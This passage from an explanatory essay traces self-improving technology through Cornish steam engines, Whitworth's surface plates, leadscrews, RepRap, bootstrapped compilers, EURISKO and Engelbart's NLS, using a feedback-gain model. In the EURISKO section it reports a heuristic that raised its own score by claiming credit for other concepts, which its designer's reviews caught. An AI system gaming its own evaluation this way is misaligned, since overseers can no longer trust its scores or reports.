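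The *Reporter*'s contribution to the rise in duty is harder to determine, because high-pressure steam was coming into use at the same time and Watt's patent, which had limited what others could build, had expired in 1800. Other regions adopted high-pressure steam much more slowly, which supports Nuvolari's account, but they also had cheaper coal.

### Does an engine that yields data do design work?

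Design work, as defined earlier, includes checking part of a successor's design. Running a Cornish engine tested its design under conditions that no calculation of the time could reproduce, and the results shaped the next engine. So Cornish engines arguably helped to design their successors.

Most people would say, with good reason, that steam engines did not improve their own design. An engine would have pumped water in the same way if nobody had counted its strokes. Engines supplied the data, but mine owners decided to collect it, Lean did the calculations, and engineers judged which features explained a good result and what to try next. The indicator came a little closer to self-improvement, since the engine's own steam moved the pencil, but someone still had to read the loop it drew and decide what to change.

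This route also provides very little feedback. Figures from an engine with a duty of 90 million were no more informative than figures from one with a duty of 20 million. Better engines might have spread more widely and given Lean more cases to report, but they did not make engineers better at interpreting those cases. A program that predicts how well an unbuilt engine will run would be different, because a better program gives designers better predictions.

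### How little steam added before 1830

Steam might also have helped its successors by making Britain richer and better able to pay engineers. Crafts estimated how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. For stationary engines, he multiplied the growth in steam horsepower per worker by steam engines' share of national income, then added the savings from cheaper steam power. Between 1760 and 1800, horsepower per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but engines accounted for only 0.1% of income, so the extra horsepower contributed about 0.004% a year. Cheaper power added another 0.005%.

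The total is therefore about 0.01% a year for 1760–1800, and Crafts puts it at 0.02% for 1800–1830. With railways included, it rose to 0.20% in 1830–1850 and peaked at 0.38% in 1850–1870, about a century after Watt's patent. The early figures are low because Britain had few steam engines. In 1830 they supplied about 160,000 horsepower, the same as water power, and made up about 1.5% of the country's capital.

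The figure for 1800–1830 is based on the assumption that steam power did not get cheaper, which was roughly true in the Manchester mills but not in Cornwall. Crafts tried to estimate how large the resulting error could be and found that it would not change his main conclusions.

The yearly figures add up to a gain from steam of about 1% in output per worker by 1830. If the resources for improving engines grew in line with national output, steam would account for about 1% of the next round of improvement, which makes k about 0.01 through this route. By 1910 the total gain is about 21%, so k would still be under 0.2 after a century and a half.

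These rough numbers cover only one route. Crafts did not try to measure how the economy would have grown without steam, or spillovers such as factories clustering in towns once steam meant they no longer needed rivers for power. National averages can also hide strong effects in coal and iron, the industries that engine builders depended on most.

The timing of improvements gives some further evidence that steam engines did not drive much of their own progress. If they had, we would expect progress to speed up as steam power spread. Britain's steam horsepower grew roughly thirteenfold between 1830 and 1870, yet the rapid improvement of the country's most efficient engines, the Cornish ones, ended around 1846. Mill engines elsewhere got much better after 1850, but largely by adopting the high pressures that Cornish engineers had used for decades.

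## Machine tools

Steam engines helped supply the makers of later engines, but machine tools such as Wilkinson's boring mill shaped the parts. Machine tools, which also include lathes, planers and grinders, make parts for other machines, including other machine tools. They are therefore the strongest candidate before computers for a technology that improved itself.

However, a tool tends to pass its own errors on to whatever it makes. If the rails that guide a cutter are slightly bowed, the surface it cuts will be slightly bowed too, and the cutting adds more errors. If each tool were simply a copy of the last, accuracy would fall over time. Nineteenth-century machine tools got far more accurate, so their makers must have had ways of removing inherited errors.

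### Making a flat surface without a flat surface

Joseph Whitworth, who set up his company in Manchester in the 1830s, wanted metal plates flat enough to serve as a standard for other work. In an account that Grace's Guide reprints, he describes putting colouring on one plate and laying another on top. The colour came off in patches that marked the high spots, instead of spreading evenly as it would have between flat plates. He scraped the high spots down until the plates matched.

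Matching doesn't prove that they are flat, however, because a bulging plate also fits a hollow one. Whitworth solved this with a third plate. Suppose plate A bulges by a thousandth of an inch in the middle. Plate B fits it if B is hollow by a thousandth, and so does plate C if C is equally hollow. But B and C don't fit each other, because putting them together leaves a gap of two thousandths. If a, b and c are the heights of the three bulges, with a hollow counting as negative, the plates fit in every pairing only when

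a + b = 0, a + c = 0 and b + c = 0

The first two equations make b equal to c, and the third then makes both of them zero, so a is zero as well.

*Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, a page on a machining website, explains that a saddle-shaped error can pass this test. Laying one plate face down on another swaps its left and right sides, so each point meets its mirror image. If all three plates have the same twist, with two diagonally opposite corners high and the other two low, the high corners always land on low ones. (This is the same twisted surface as Jefferson's mouldboard.) Rotating one plate a quarter turn puts high corners against high corners and exposes the error, but the machinist has to know to do it.

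The work is slow and needs careful people, but it doesn't need precision tools, as Hackaday's *When Nearly Flat Isn't Really Flat* (2023) points out. *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, from an old workshop manual, tells the worker to switch from a file to a hand scraper as the plates get closer to flat. It also recommends a paper screen to cut the glare from the metal, with a candle behind it at night, so the worker can see the smallest patches of colour.

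Once a workshop had three good plates, it could use any of them as a pattern for more. *The testing of plane surfaces*, a 1912 Royal Society paper, describes this as normal practice and says that the only way to make a true plane without a pattern is to make three together.

According to the Linda Hall Library, Henry Maudslay, the London engineer who trained Whitworth, could make surfaces true to a thousandth of an inch, and Whitworth's were a hundred times flatter. Matching plates in threes can't explain the difference, because Whitworth followed Maudslay in doing this, according to the Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box*. Finer scraping and more patient checking probably account for much of it.

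### Cutting a better screw with a worse one

Screws raise a similar problem. The Linda Hall Library credits Maudslay with inventing the screw-cutting lathe, in which a metal rod turns while a long screw, the leadscrew, pulls the cutting tool along beside it. Gears connect the rod to the leadscrew, so the tool moves a fixed distance for each turn of the rod and cuts a regular thread. If the leadscrew's thread is uneven, the new thread will be uneven in the same places.

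To correct errors in a lathe's leadscrew, a machinist can first measure how far the tool is from where it should be at each point along the lathe. A nut connects the tool's carriage to the leadscrew, and turning the nut slightly shifts the carriage. With ten threads to the inch, a full turn of the nut moves the carriage a tenth of an inch, so a hundredth of a turn moves it a thousandth of an inch. The machinist can cut a metal strip whose edge rises and falls with the measured error and fix it along the lathe. As the carriage passes, a lever on the nut follows the edge and turns the nut by the right amount, so the lathe cuts a more accurate screw than its own leadscrew.

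A long nut can also reduce error by averaging, because it presses on many threads at once and settles near their average position. If the threads' errors are random and independent, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of threads, so a nut that spans 16 threads cuts it to a quarter. But if every thread is too wide by the same amount, the average is wrong by that amount too, and the error can be detected only by measuring against something other than the leadscrew.

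After either procedure, the machinist can install the new, more accurate screw in the lathe and repeat the process. The leadscrew therefore helps make its successor, which is fabrication in the terms used earlier. But the lathe can't detect its own errors. The machinist has to measure them, or at least know that a longer nut will even them out.

### Marx on machines made by machines

Karl Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that modern industry had to "construct machines by machines" before it could become self-sufficient. As long as craftsmen built machines by hand, the supply depended on workers with good eyes and skilled hands, whose numbers could grow only gradually. Machines were also becoming too large, complicated and regular to build by hand. Marx's examples include the hydraulic press and the power loom.

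Marx argued that making machines by machine required a strong, controllable source of power and a way to produce accurate lines, planes, circles and cylinders in metal. The steam engine already provided the power. He credited Maudslay with solving the second problem through the slide rest, a holder that grips the cutting tool and guides it along the work. Marx observed that the slide rest replaced the hand itself, not any particular tool. He also noticed that steam engines powered the boring mills needed to make the cylinders of large steam engines.

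*Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63* quotes Andrew Ure, a writer on factories, who reported that planing and drilling machines had replaced the "dexterous hands" of filers and drillers. Marx was writing about who shaped the parts, not who designed them, and neither he nor Ure claimed that a machine had designed a better planer.

Machines had not completely replaced hand work, even in shaping parts. The Royal Society's *Scraping a suface plate* reproduces an engraving of a workman scraping a Whitworth plate by hand, from a book published in 1877, ten years after *Capital*. Machines did much of the cutting by then, but workmen still made by hand the flat surfaces that engineers used to check it.

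### How solutions passed between industries

Marx also remarked that people built steam engines and spinning machines before anyone made a living solely by building them. Rosenberg (1963) quotes this remark in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, a study of how specialist machine makers emerged in the United States. Until about 1840, a single American workshop might build many kinds of machinery for nearby customers. Railways then made it cheaper to ship machines over long distances, so firms could specialise.

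Rosenberg's main idea is *technological convergence*. Guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars are very different products, but making any of them involves cutting metal accurately, and often in the same ways. A technique that solved a problem for one industry could therefore help another. He gives many examples, including these:

| Technique | Earlier use | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Blanchard's lathe for irregular shapes | Gunstocks | Shoemakers' lasts |
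| Forging with dies | Guns, by 1827 | Sewing machines, by 1856 |
| Moulding press for castings | Sewing machines, around 1873 | Hardware in general |
| New turret lathes | Bicycle wheel hubs | Locomotive crankpins |

Some of the advances that spread between industries also improved machine tools themselves. Brown and Sharpe, a leading tool builder, began producing automatic gear cutters in 1877, and lathes and milling machines also contain gears. In 1902 the firm applied hydraulic feed to its grinding machines, a technique that makes any machine tool easier to run automatically. Ball bearings needed hardened balls of identical size, and the historian Robert Woodbury, whom Rosenberg quotes, thought only grinding could produce them. A builder could then put better gears and bearings into the next grinding machine.

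This circle is stronger than the one at Wilkinson's ironworks, because a more accurate gear makes a machine tool run more accurately. People carried most of the knowledge involved. Albert Eames, who introduced the moulding press at a sewing-machine company, had worked in firearms. The first American "Columbia" bicycles were made in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford in 1878, and England's earliest bicycles also came from a sewing-machine company.

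*Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned about the machine tool industry* (Bresnahan, 2019) emphasises the collective learning in Rosenberg's account, through which toolmakers built up a shared pool of knowledge. Bresnahan had earlier helped to define general-purpose technologies, and the machine-tool industry fits the market feedback in that definition well. After 1900, for example, carmakers bought 25% to 30% of the industry's output, which gave toolmakers a strong reason to solve carmakers' problems. But the tools themselves did not contribute the knowledge that toolmakers built up.

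### Copying without improving: RepRap

RepRap, a modern machine tool, illustrates the difference between copying a machine and improving it. It is a 3D printer that builds objects from layers of melted plastic, and it can print many of its own parts. Adrian Bowyer of Bath University started the project in 2004, and he and his colleagues gave the designs away so that owners could print parts for more printers.

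*RepRap*, by Jones, Haufe and colleagues, counts a 3D printer as replicated if the copy is within specified tolerances and works as well as the original. The first copy met this standard in May 2008. Its parent had printed all of its plastic parts except a belt tensioner, which the new machine printed for itself in about 20 minutes. Each printer has adjustment screws, so small errors don't have to build up from one copy to the next, but a person has to make the adjustments, usually with digital callipers that the printer can't make.

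A RepRap's printed parts were 48% of the total excluding nuts, bolts and washers, but only 13% including them. RepRap's website later gave a figure of 70%, with the electronic chips still coming from outside. The printer also can't make its motors, and people have to assemble it. Sells's *Towards a self-manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* (2009) lists cable, solenoids and the heating element as other parts it was unlikely to make until the far future.

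Even if all those gaps disappeared and a RepRap could print, assemble and adjust a complete copy of itself, the copies would be no better than the original. *RepRap*, a set of slides from the project's early days, states, "People will improve the design." Existing printers could then make the new parts.

The team behind the RepRap 3D printer improved its design with help from users. The first mechanism for feeding plastic into the printer used a heavy stack of wheels because the plastic was so slippery. Vik Olliver, a team member, replaced the wheels with a single threaded rod. A less slippery plastic later let the team return to a simpler version of the wheels. Olliver also tried a plant-based plastic, mainly for environmental reasons, and found that it warped much less as it cooled. Users posted further suggestions online, and the team built many of them into the second version, called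 Mendel.

Mendel's materials cost €350, compared with €500 for the first version, and it weighed half as much. But it was no faster, positioned its nozzle no more accurately, and could make about the same share of its own parts. It could print somewhat larger objects, and its lower price may have attracted more people who could suggest improvements. Otherwise, there is little sign that it was better than the first version at helping to produce a third.

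Copying didn't work as the team had hoped, even as a way of making more printers. There were four RepRaps at the start of 2008 and an estimated 4,500 related machines by 2010, though the team couldn't tell how many had come from other RepRaps. Hackaday's *Getting It Right By Getting It Wrong* (2016) reports that hardly any owners print other printers, and that mass-produced machines cost much less.

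### What limited the gain in accuracy

Machine tools did better than RepRap because each round of correction could make the next tool more accurate. A simple model shows why this doesn't go on forever. Suppose a leadscrew has an error e. The machinist's correction removes a fraction r of it, but measuring and cutting add a new error m. The next screw's error is then

(1 − r)e + m

If the first screw is out by 10 thousandths of an inch, r is one half and m is 1 thousandth, the next four screws are out by 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 thousandths. The error approaches m/r, or 2 thousandths, but never falls below it. A workshop that starts with a better screw will approach this limit sooner but can't get below it either. To do that, the machinist has to measure better, cut more cleanly or remove more of the old error.

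In the three-plate method, r is close to 1. Scraping removes nearly all of the errors that earlier tools left in the plates, so the final flatness depends on how small a high spot the colour reveals and how carefully the worker scrapes it. The method therefore works without precision tools, and better tools add little to it.

Machine tools could, however, help to reduce m by making better measuring instruments. *The testing of plane surfaces* notes that the accuracy of a measuring machine depends directly on how flat its guideways are. Flatter guideways let the machine find smaller errors, including errors in the next set of guideways. This was probably the strongest feedback in the history of machine tools, because an improvement in the product made the next improvement easier.

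But that loop also needed ideas from outside. The same paper mentions Michelson's interferometer, which measures distances using light waves. Its guideways came from a workshop, but the idea of measuring with light came from physics. So did the standard of measurement, the wavelength of light, which no machine tool sets. People also decided how accurate each part needed to be, since extreme accuracy was worth paying for in ball bearings but not in gate hinges.

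The size of atoms also limits precision. If two more generations of engineers had each matched Whitworth's hundredfold gain over Maudslay, the second would have worked to a billionth of an inch, which is smaller than an atom.

Better machine tools can make the next ones cheaper as well as more accurate, but this feedback through cost is also limited. Suppose, for illustration, that machine tools account for a fifth of the cost of building a lathe, and the rest goes on wages, metal, design and so on. If machine tools become 10% cheaper, the next lathe becomes about 2% cheaper, so k is about 0.2. Through this route, k can't exceed machine tools' share of the cost, which is always below 1.

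The industry's productivity figures show no sign of a stronger effect. Duke and Brand (1981) found that output per hour in the American machine-tool industry rose by 1.1% a year between 1958 and 1980, compared with 2.8% in manufacturing as a whole. These figures don't measure k, since other manufacturers used the same machine tools, and Duke and Brand attributed much of the slow growth to weak demand and to firms keeping skilled workers during slumps. Still, if better machine tools had greatly sped up the production of machine tools, it would be surprising for the industry to fall so far behind its customers.

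## Compilers and EURISKO: programs applied to themselves

A lathe can cut parts for a better lathe, but it can't work on the design. A program's design is text that other programs can process, and some programs can process their own. Compilers have translated their own source code since around 1960. EURISKO, an AI program from the early 1980s, went further and changed some of the rules it used to make changes.

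### How a compiler compiles itself

An optimising compiler translates a programmer's source code into machine code for the processor and tries to make that machine code fast. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (Lopes and Regehr, 2018) gives a small example from the Go programming language's compiler. XOR is an operation on two numbers, and applying it twice with the same number cancels out. So wherever the compiler finds x XOR (x XOR y), it can write y instead and save two operations.

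A compiler is itself a program, so programmers can write it in the language that it translates. They then need some other way to translate it the first time:

1. Write a simple compiler for the new language in a language that already has a compiler.
2. Write a better compiler in the new language itself. Call its source code S.
3. Use the simple compiler to translate S. The result is a working compiler, C₁.
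4. Use C₁ to translate S again. The result is C₂.

C₁ and C₂ come from the same source code, S, so they translate any program in the same way. But the simple compiler produced inefficient machine code for C₁, so C₁ runs slowly even though the code it produces is good. C₁ applies all the optimisations in S when it compiles S into C₂, so C₂ runs faster. If C₁ takes 60 seconds to translate S and C₂ is 20% faster, C₂ takes 50 seconds.

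Suppose C₂ translates S to make C₃. Since C₁ and C₂ translate S in the same way, C₃ is identical to C₂ and also takes 50 seconds. Every later round gives the same result. Programmers use this as a test. The standard way to build GCC, a widely used C compiler, is to compile it three times and compare the last two copies. If they differ, there is a bug somewhere.

The process settles because an optimising compiler must not change what a program does. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states this requirement precisely for a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Unless the source program can go wrong, the machine code's observable behaviour must be one that the source program allows. A compiler that obeys this rule can make itself faster, but it can't give itself a new optimisation, because it would then translate programs differently. New optimisations have to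 come from changes to its source code.

A compiler does design work in a narrow sense when it chooses faster machine code, because it is searching for part of its successor's design. Steam engines and lathes don't do this. But if the compiler's source code stays the same, the feedback gain k is zero from C₂ onwards.

### When a faster compiler finds more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, pointed out an exception in 2008. Suppose a compiler has so many possible optimisations to try that it always runs out of time, and keeps whatever speedups it has found by then. A faster version would search further before the deadline and so produce better code, including for itself.

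In his example, the first round makes the compiler 20% faster, so it can do 20% more searching in the same time. If that finds 20% more speedup, the gain grows by a fifth of 20%, which is 4%, and the next version is 24% faster than the original. The extra 4% leads to another 0.8%, and so on. If s is the speed of one version, with the unoptimised compiler as 1, the speed of the next is

1 + 0.2s

This gives 1.2, 1.24, 1.248 and so on, levelling off at 1.25. Here k is 0.2, and multiplying the initial 20% gain by 1/(1 − k) gives the final 25% gain.

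The example assumes that optimisation is linear, so that twice as much searching finds twice as much speedup. Yudkowsky called this unrealistic, and the result depends on it more than it might seem. *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) compared the speed of standard test programs with and without optimisation. One of them, GCC, ran 2.8 times as fast when optimised. In the same linear model, the speed of the next version is 1 + 1.8s, where s is the speed of the current one, so the speed rises to 2.8, then 6.0, then 11.9, and keeps growing without limit.

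This does not happen when programmers recompile GCC, partly because optimisations have diminishing returns. According to Lopes and Regehr, compilers start with basic optimisations that are always a good idea, and the benefit of later ones is less clear. In Yudkowsky's example, if the speedup grew with the square root of the amount of searching, the compiler would level off at about 22% rather than 25%.

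Another reason is that most compilers don't stop at a time limit. Lopes and Regehr say that compilers rarely have time to make every obviously desirable change, which sounds like Yudkowsky's exception. But developers usually set fixed limits on how much a compiler tries, so that it gives the same output on fast and slow computers. A faster compiler therefore finishes sooner, but it finds nothing more until somebody raises the limits.

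### How quickly compilers have improved

Scott was testing an estimate that Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher, had made in 1998. Proebsting assumed that optimisation made programs about four times as fast and that researchers had worked on it for about 36 years. That is one doubling every 18 years, or 4% a year. Hardware was improving by about 60% a year at the time.

Scott found that optimisation made programs that mostly handle whole numbers 3.3 times as fast on average, and scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. The gains come to just under 3% and just under 5% a year over 45 years of research. Lopes and Regehr think that even 4% a year is probably too high. They call this kind of test "obvious but wrong", because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. Scott acknowledges that his compiler still made some improvements with optimisation switched off.

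Compiling the same program with an old compiler and a new one is a better test. Kapoulkine (2022), in a blog post also called *On Proebsting's Law*, did this with two versions of LLVM, another widely used compiler system, released about ten years apart. The newer one produced code that ran 10–20% faster, which is only 1–2% a year. Kapoulkine warned that the test was unscientific, and he had already tuned the code by hand, which left the compiler less to improve. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) compares versions of GCC released nine years apart and finds that running time fell by about 27% at a high optimisation setting. That is about 3.6% a year, close to Proebsting's figure, but it comes from a single artificial program.

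In both comparisons the newer compiler was slower. Developers had used the extra time for more optimisation, as in Yudkowsky's example, so we can compare the gain in the compiled code's speed with the extra work. LLVM took about twice as long to compile optimised code, doing about 120% more work to make the code at most 20% faster, a ratio of under 0.2. GCC took about 42% longer and produced code that was 37% faster, a ratio of about 0.9. Both ratios are below 1, even though they are too high as estimates of k because they attribute the gains from every optimisation that people invented in those years to the extra running time.

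Programmers can also use a program's past behaviour to improve its next compilation. In *profile-guided optimisation*, they run the program on typical inputs and record which parts run most often. The compiler then uses this record to choose which parts to optimise most. *From Profiling to Optimization* (2025) traces work on this and related methods back to 1971. The record is a little like *Lean's Engine Reporter*, except that the compiler uses it without an engineer to interpret it. Developers can apply the method to a compiler by recording what it does while it compiles. But repeating this soon adds little too, because the recompiled compiler still makes the same decisions about the same inputs, so a second record contains almost nothing new.

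Compilers have probably helped later compilers most by making the people who write them more productive. Without a compiler, programmers would have to write the next one in something close to machine code, which is slow and error-prone. This was a large gain, but it came mainly from having a usable compiler at all, and nobody has measured how much each later improvement added. Proebsting suggested that researchers might do better to work on programmers' productivity than on optimisation. Douglas Engelbart had organised a laboratory around a similar idea in the 1960s.

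### EURISKO's rules about rules

Douglas Lenat of Stanford University designed EURISKO to revise its own methods, unlike compilers, which can't revise their own optimisations. EURISKO grew out of his earlier program AM, the Automated Mathematician, which started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. One was to look for examples of a new concept, and another was to try a more general version of any concept that had few examples. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that AM progressed from sets to numbers, arithmetic and primes. After about 200 discoveries, however, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

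Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit the number theory that AM had reached. He added new ones by hand, which helped slightly. He then designed EURISKO to look for new heuristics itself.

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the EURISKO program stores every concept as a "unit" with labelled slots for its properties. One slot holds a score, up to 1,000, for how valuable the concept is. Heuristics are units too, so a heuristic can work on other heuristics just as it works on numbers or spaceships. EURISKO could apply a rule like AM's, about generalising concepts that have few examples, to a type of number, to a heuristic that rarely proved relevant, or to a heuristic for revising heuristics. Lenat saw no need to treat these as separate levels.

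### The Traveller fleets

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game whose players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Players chose about 50 features for each ship and could have up to 100 ships, so no computer could try every combination. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that a fleet like this was best.

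EURISKO made changes to the fleet and simulated battles between the versions. After each battle, it compared the two fleets and proposed several rules that would have favoured the winner. It then checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one rule fit, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. One resulting rule was that the best choice is usually almost, but not quite, extreme.

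The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 50 ships while sinking 19 of the enemy's 20. It also included a tiny ship that ordinary ships could not hit. This idea came from a simulated battle in which one side's only survivor was a lifeboat. Lenat entered the fleet in a tournament at the 1981 Origins games convention and won, although he had never played the game.

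Many of the discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat accepted that little of this would apply to a real navy.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a very different fleet. He told Johnson that they announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament, which would have been too little time for EURISKO to find a winning design the first year. It succeeded in 1982 because many of its general heuristics, including the one about nearly extreme choices, still worked. This is good evidence that some of EURISKO's discoveries made later ones easier. But the knowledge that carried over was about designing Traveller fleets, and it didn't necessarily make EURISKO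 better at finding heuristics in general.

Lenat also contributed a great deal. EURISKO spent about 1,300 hours of computer time on the game, and he went through its results roughly every 12 hours, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO about 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a sceptical post from 2013, argues that even 40% is probably too generous to EURISKO, since Lenat was trying to promote it. On that view, Lenat won the tournament himself and used EURISKO to run simulations that would have been tedious by hand.

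### How far EURISKO improved itself

Lenat tried EURISKO in several other fields. In chip design, it found a new layout for a memory cell, but the layout worked best on the surface of a Möbius strip, a loop with a half twist. In mathematics, it examined about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours, and 200 of them were interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, such as a rule that it is usually worth looking for a fast way to reverse a calculation. Seven were new types of slot, which gave the program new ways to describe things. But Lenat regretted that it had found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, the fields it was working in.

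EURISKO could also work on its own program. Johnson reports that EURISKO made parts of itself more efficient after Lenat gave it concepts about Lisp, the language he had written it in. This resembles what an optimising compiler does to itself. Lenat had also stored the procedure that controlled the whole program as units, hoping that EURISKO would improve it too. Its attempts "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed partly to its poor grasp of programming.

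Another problem was that a EURISKO heuristic could raise its own score without improving anything, because heuristics could change the records behind their scores. Lenat noticed that one heuristic's score kept rising, as if it were unusually valuable, but it only found the concepts with the highest scores and entered its own name as their creator. EURISKO took part in direction, that is, in deciding what counted as an improvement, which neither compilers nor any of the older machines did. But because heuristics could inflate their scores, Lenat's regular checks were necessary.

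### Why it stalled

Lenat's explanation is about how the program represented ideas. AM's concepts were short pieces of Lisp code, and it made new ones by changing the code slightly. This worked because Lisp is closely related to mathematics. For example, replacing y with x in the code for x times y gives squaring, a useful concept. Lenat found that the same kinds of change to heuristics written in Lisp nearly always produced useless results.

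For EURISKO, Lenat developed a new language that split each heuristic across dozens of slots, so that small changes usually produced something meaningful. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute AM's limits to its failure to find powerful heuristics for the new fields it had opened up. If they are right, a discovery program needs a new language whenever it reaches a new kind of subject. A passage in *Doug Lenat* (2023), a blog post that reprints some of this work, describes the next aim as getting EURISKO to extend its vocabulary of slots automatically. EURISKO had invented a few slots, but people had designed most of the language.

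Yudkowsky thinks EURISKO stalled because it lacked insight, by which he means the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Its changes to itself were either blind or the product of simple rules, so each improvement led to too few others to sustain the process, and the feedback gain k was below 1.

Lenat's account is more useful because it identifies something that can be changed and predicts the result. He changed the language, and more of the new heuristics made sense. Yudkowsky's account fits the outcome, but it gives no way to recognise insight except by whether a program keeps improving. The two accounts are compatible, since finding a good way to represent a new subject is a clear case of insight, and Lenat mostly had to do it himself.

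The effort of testing heuristics may also have contributed. Lenat noted that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic helps. By the same reasoning, testing a heuristic that revises other heuristics, the kind of change that might have improved EURISKO most, could take about a hundred times as much.

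### Whether anyone has reproduced the results

EURISKO won its tournaments in public, but almost everything known about how it did so comes from Lenat, who did not release the code. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that AM had not led to the automated super-mathematicians it seemed to promise. Haase had built his own version of EURISKO, called CYRANO, which also got from set theory to numbers. That supports Lenat's general method, but not the Traveller or chip-design results. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) reports no known confirmation of Lenat's results and describes a failed attempt to work out the program's main loop from his papers.

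The code turned up in November 2023, after Lenat's death. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding it in a public archive of old Stanford files, along with files related to Traveller. The programmer seveno4 then got EURISKO running with almost no changes and gives instructions in *EURISKO*. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the fleet or chip-design work. It may now be possible to run the program without removing its bad heuristics every morning, which would test Lenat's 60/40 estimate better than anything available in his lifetime.

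## Engelbart's plan for tools that improve tools

Lenat wanted EURISKO to improve itself with as little help as possible. About twenty years earlier, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, had proposed that a small group of people build computer tools for their own use, with each tool helping them build the next one faster. Engelbart planned this loop, whereas the similar one at Wilkinson's ironworks was a by-product of the business.

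### The person and the tools as one system

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, listed four things that extend what people can do with their native abilities:

- *Artefacts* are physical objects for handling materials or symbols, such as a pencil or a computer.
- *Language* is the set of concepts a person uses to divide up the world, with the symbols attached to them.
- *Methodology* covers the procedures and strategies a person uses to solve problems.
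- *Training* makes a person skilled enough to use the other three.

An adult who had never come across cars or libraries couldn't drive through traffic or request a book, however good their eyes, hands and brain. Engelbart therefore wanted to improve the trained person and their language, artefacts and methods as a single system. He expected a change in one part to lead to changes in the others. For example, a screen that lets writers move paragraphs is more useful once they learn to draft out of order, and drafting out of order makes them want better commands for moving text.

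Engelbart doubted that intelligence was the limit on people's effectiveness, and he saw no reason why their effectiveness shouldn't improve as much as travel had since the days of horses and sailing ships.

Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers, because it is fairly easy to test whether a program works and programs are already in a form that a computer can process. Better programming would also speed up the research itself, because the researchers had to write programs to build their tools. He called this the plan's "regenerative" feature. He suggested having groups of four to six people work on getting better at their own jobs.

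Engelbart had earlier favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects and careful records. By 1962 he had decided that if a group was making progress, its members would be able to tell without sophisticated measurement. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, the group would need a more scientific approach. This was a sensible way to build tools quickly, but it left little evidence of how much each tool helped in building the next.

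### Improving how improvement is done

*An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ*, from the Doug Engelbart Institute, explains how Engelbart later divided an organisation's work into three activities. Activity A is the organisation's main work, such as building mousetraps. Activity B improves how people do A, perhaps by giving them new tools. Activity C improves B, for instance by finding better ways to decide which changes are worth making. The Institute says most organisations already do all three, but do C weakly and haphazardly.

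Suppose B work makes a firm 5 units better at building mousetraps every year, for a total of 50 units after ten years. If C work also raises the yearly gain by one unit each year, the gains rise from 5 units in the first year to 14 in the tenth, for a total of 95. This is nearly twice as much, but it isn't compound growth, because the C work itself doesn't improve.

The Institute expects compound growth because what people learn while improving A and B should also help them improve C. Whether this happens depends on the strength of this last link, that is, on the feedback gain, k. The Institute describes what would happen if the link were strong, but doesn't measure its strength.

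### How NLS helped to build NLS

Engelbart's group called its tool NLS, for "oNLine System". *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes twelve workstations connected to one shared computer. Each had a screen, a keyboard, a mouse and a five-key handset for entering commands with one hand. Users arranged text as an outline that they could expand or collapse to its headings, and they could jump to a passage by name.

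The researchers were their own experimental subjects. They aimed to do all their work in NLS, including plans, programs, memos and reports, and called their task an "interesting (recursive) assignment".

Their work on NLS's commands is a good example. To delete a word, a user typed D and then W, pointed at the word with the mouse and pressed a key to confirm. The group changed how it designed such commands in four steps:

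1. At first the researchers specified each command in a chart of boxes and arrows.
2. They wanted specifications that they could edit in NLS, so they devised a language for writing them as outlined text.
3. A programmer could then open the file in NLS, jump to the lines for "Delete Word", and keep related lines fixed at the top of the screen while reading the rest.
4. Once the programmer had changed the text, a translator program turned it into the part of NLS that responded to users' commands.

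The group could often change how NLS behaved just by editing a file in NLS, and the new version might make the next file easier to edit. The file was also expected to give users an exact description of every command. Completely new operations took more programming, which the researchers also did in NLS.

The translator did design work in the same narrow sense as a compiler. The rest of NLS stored and displayed designs that people worked out. Still, NLS helped its designers work on it faster, which is more than a steam engine did for engine designers. Engelbart and English wrote that working this way greatly reduced the effort of adding new functions, but they gave no figure. They cited experiments in which the mouse was faster and more accurate than the light pen and the joystick, but pointing at text is a small part of building a computer system.

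### The 1968 demonstration and what followed

In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the system to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. According to a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, this was the first time the public had seen a computer mouse. The audience also saw hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart's group had also tried laying live video of a colleague's face over the text both people were reading.

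The demonstration showed that the tools worked and were years ahead of what most people in computing used, but it couldn't show whether they had made the group much faster at building tools.

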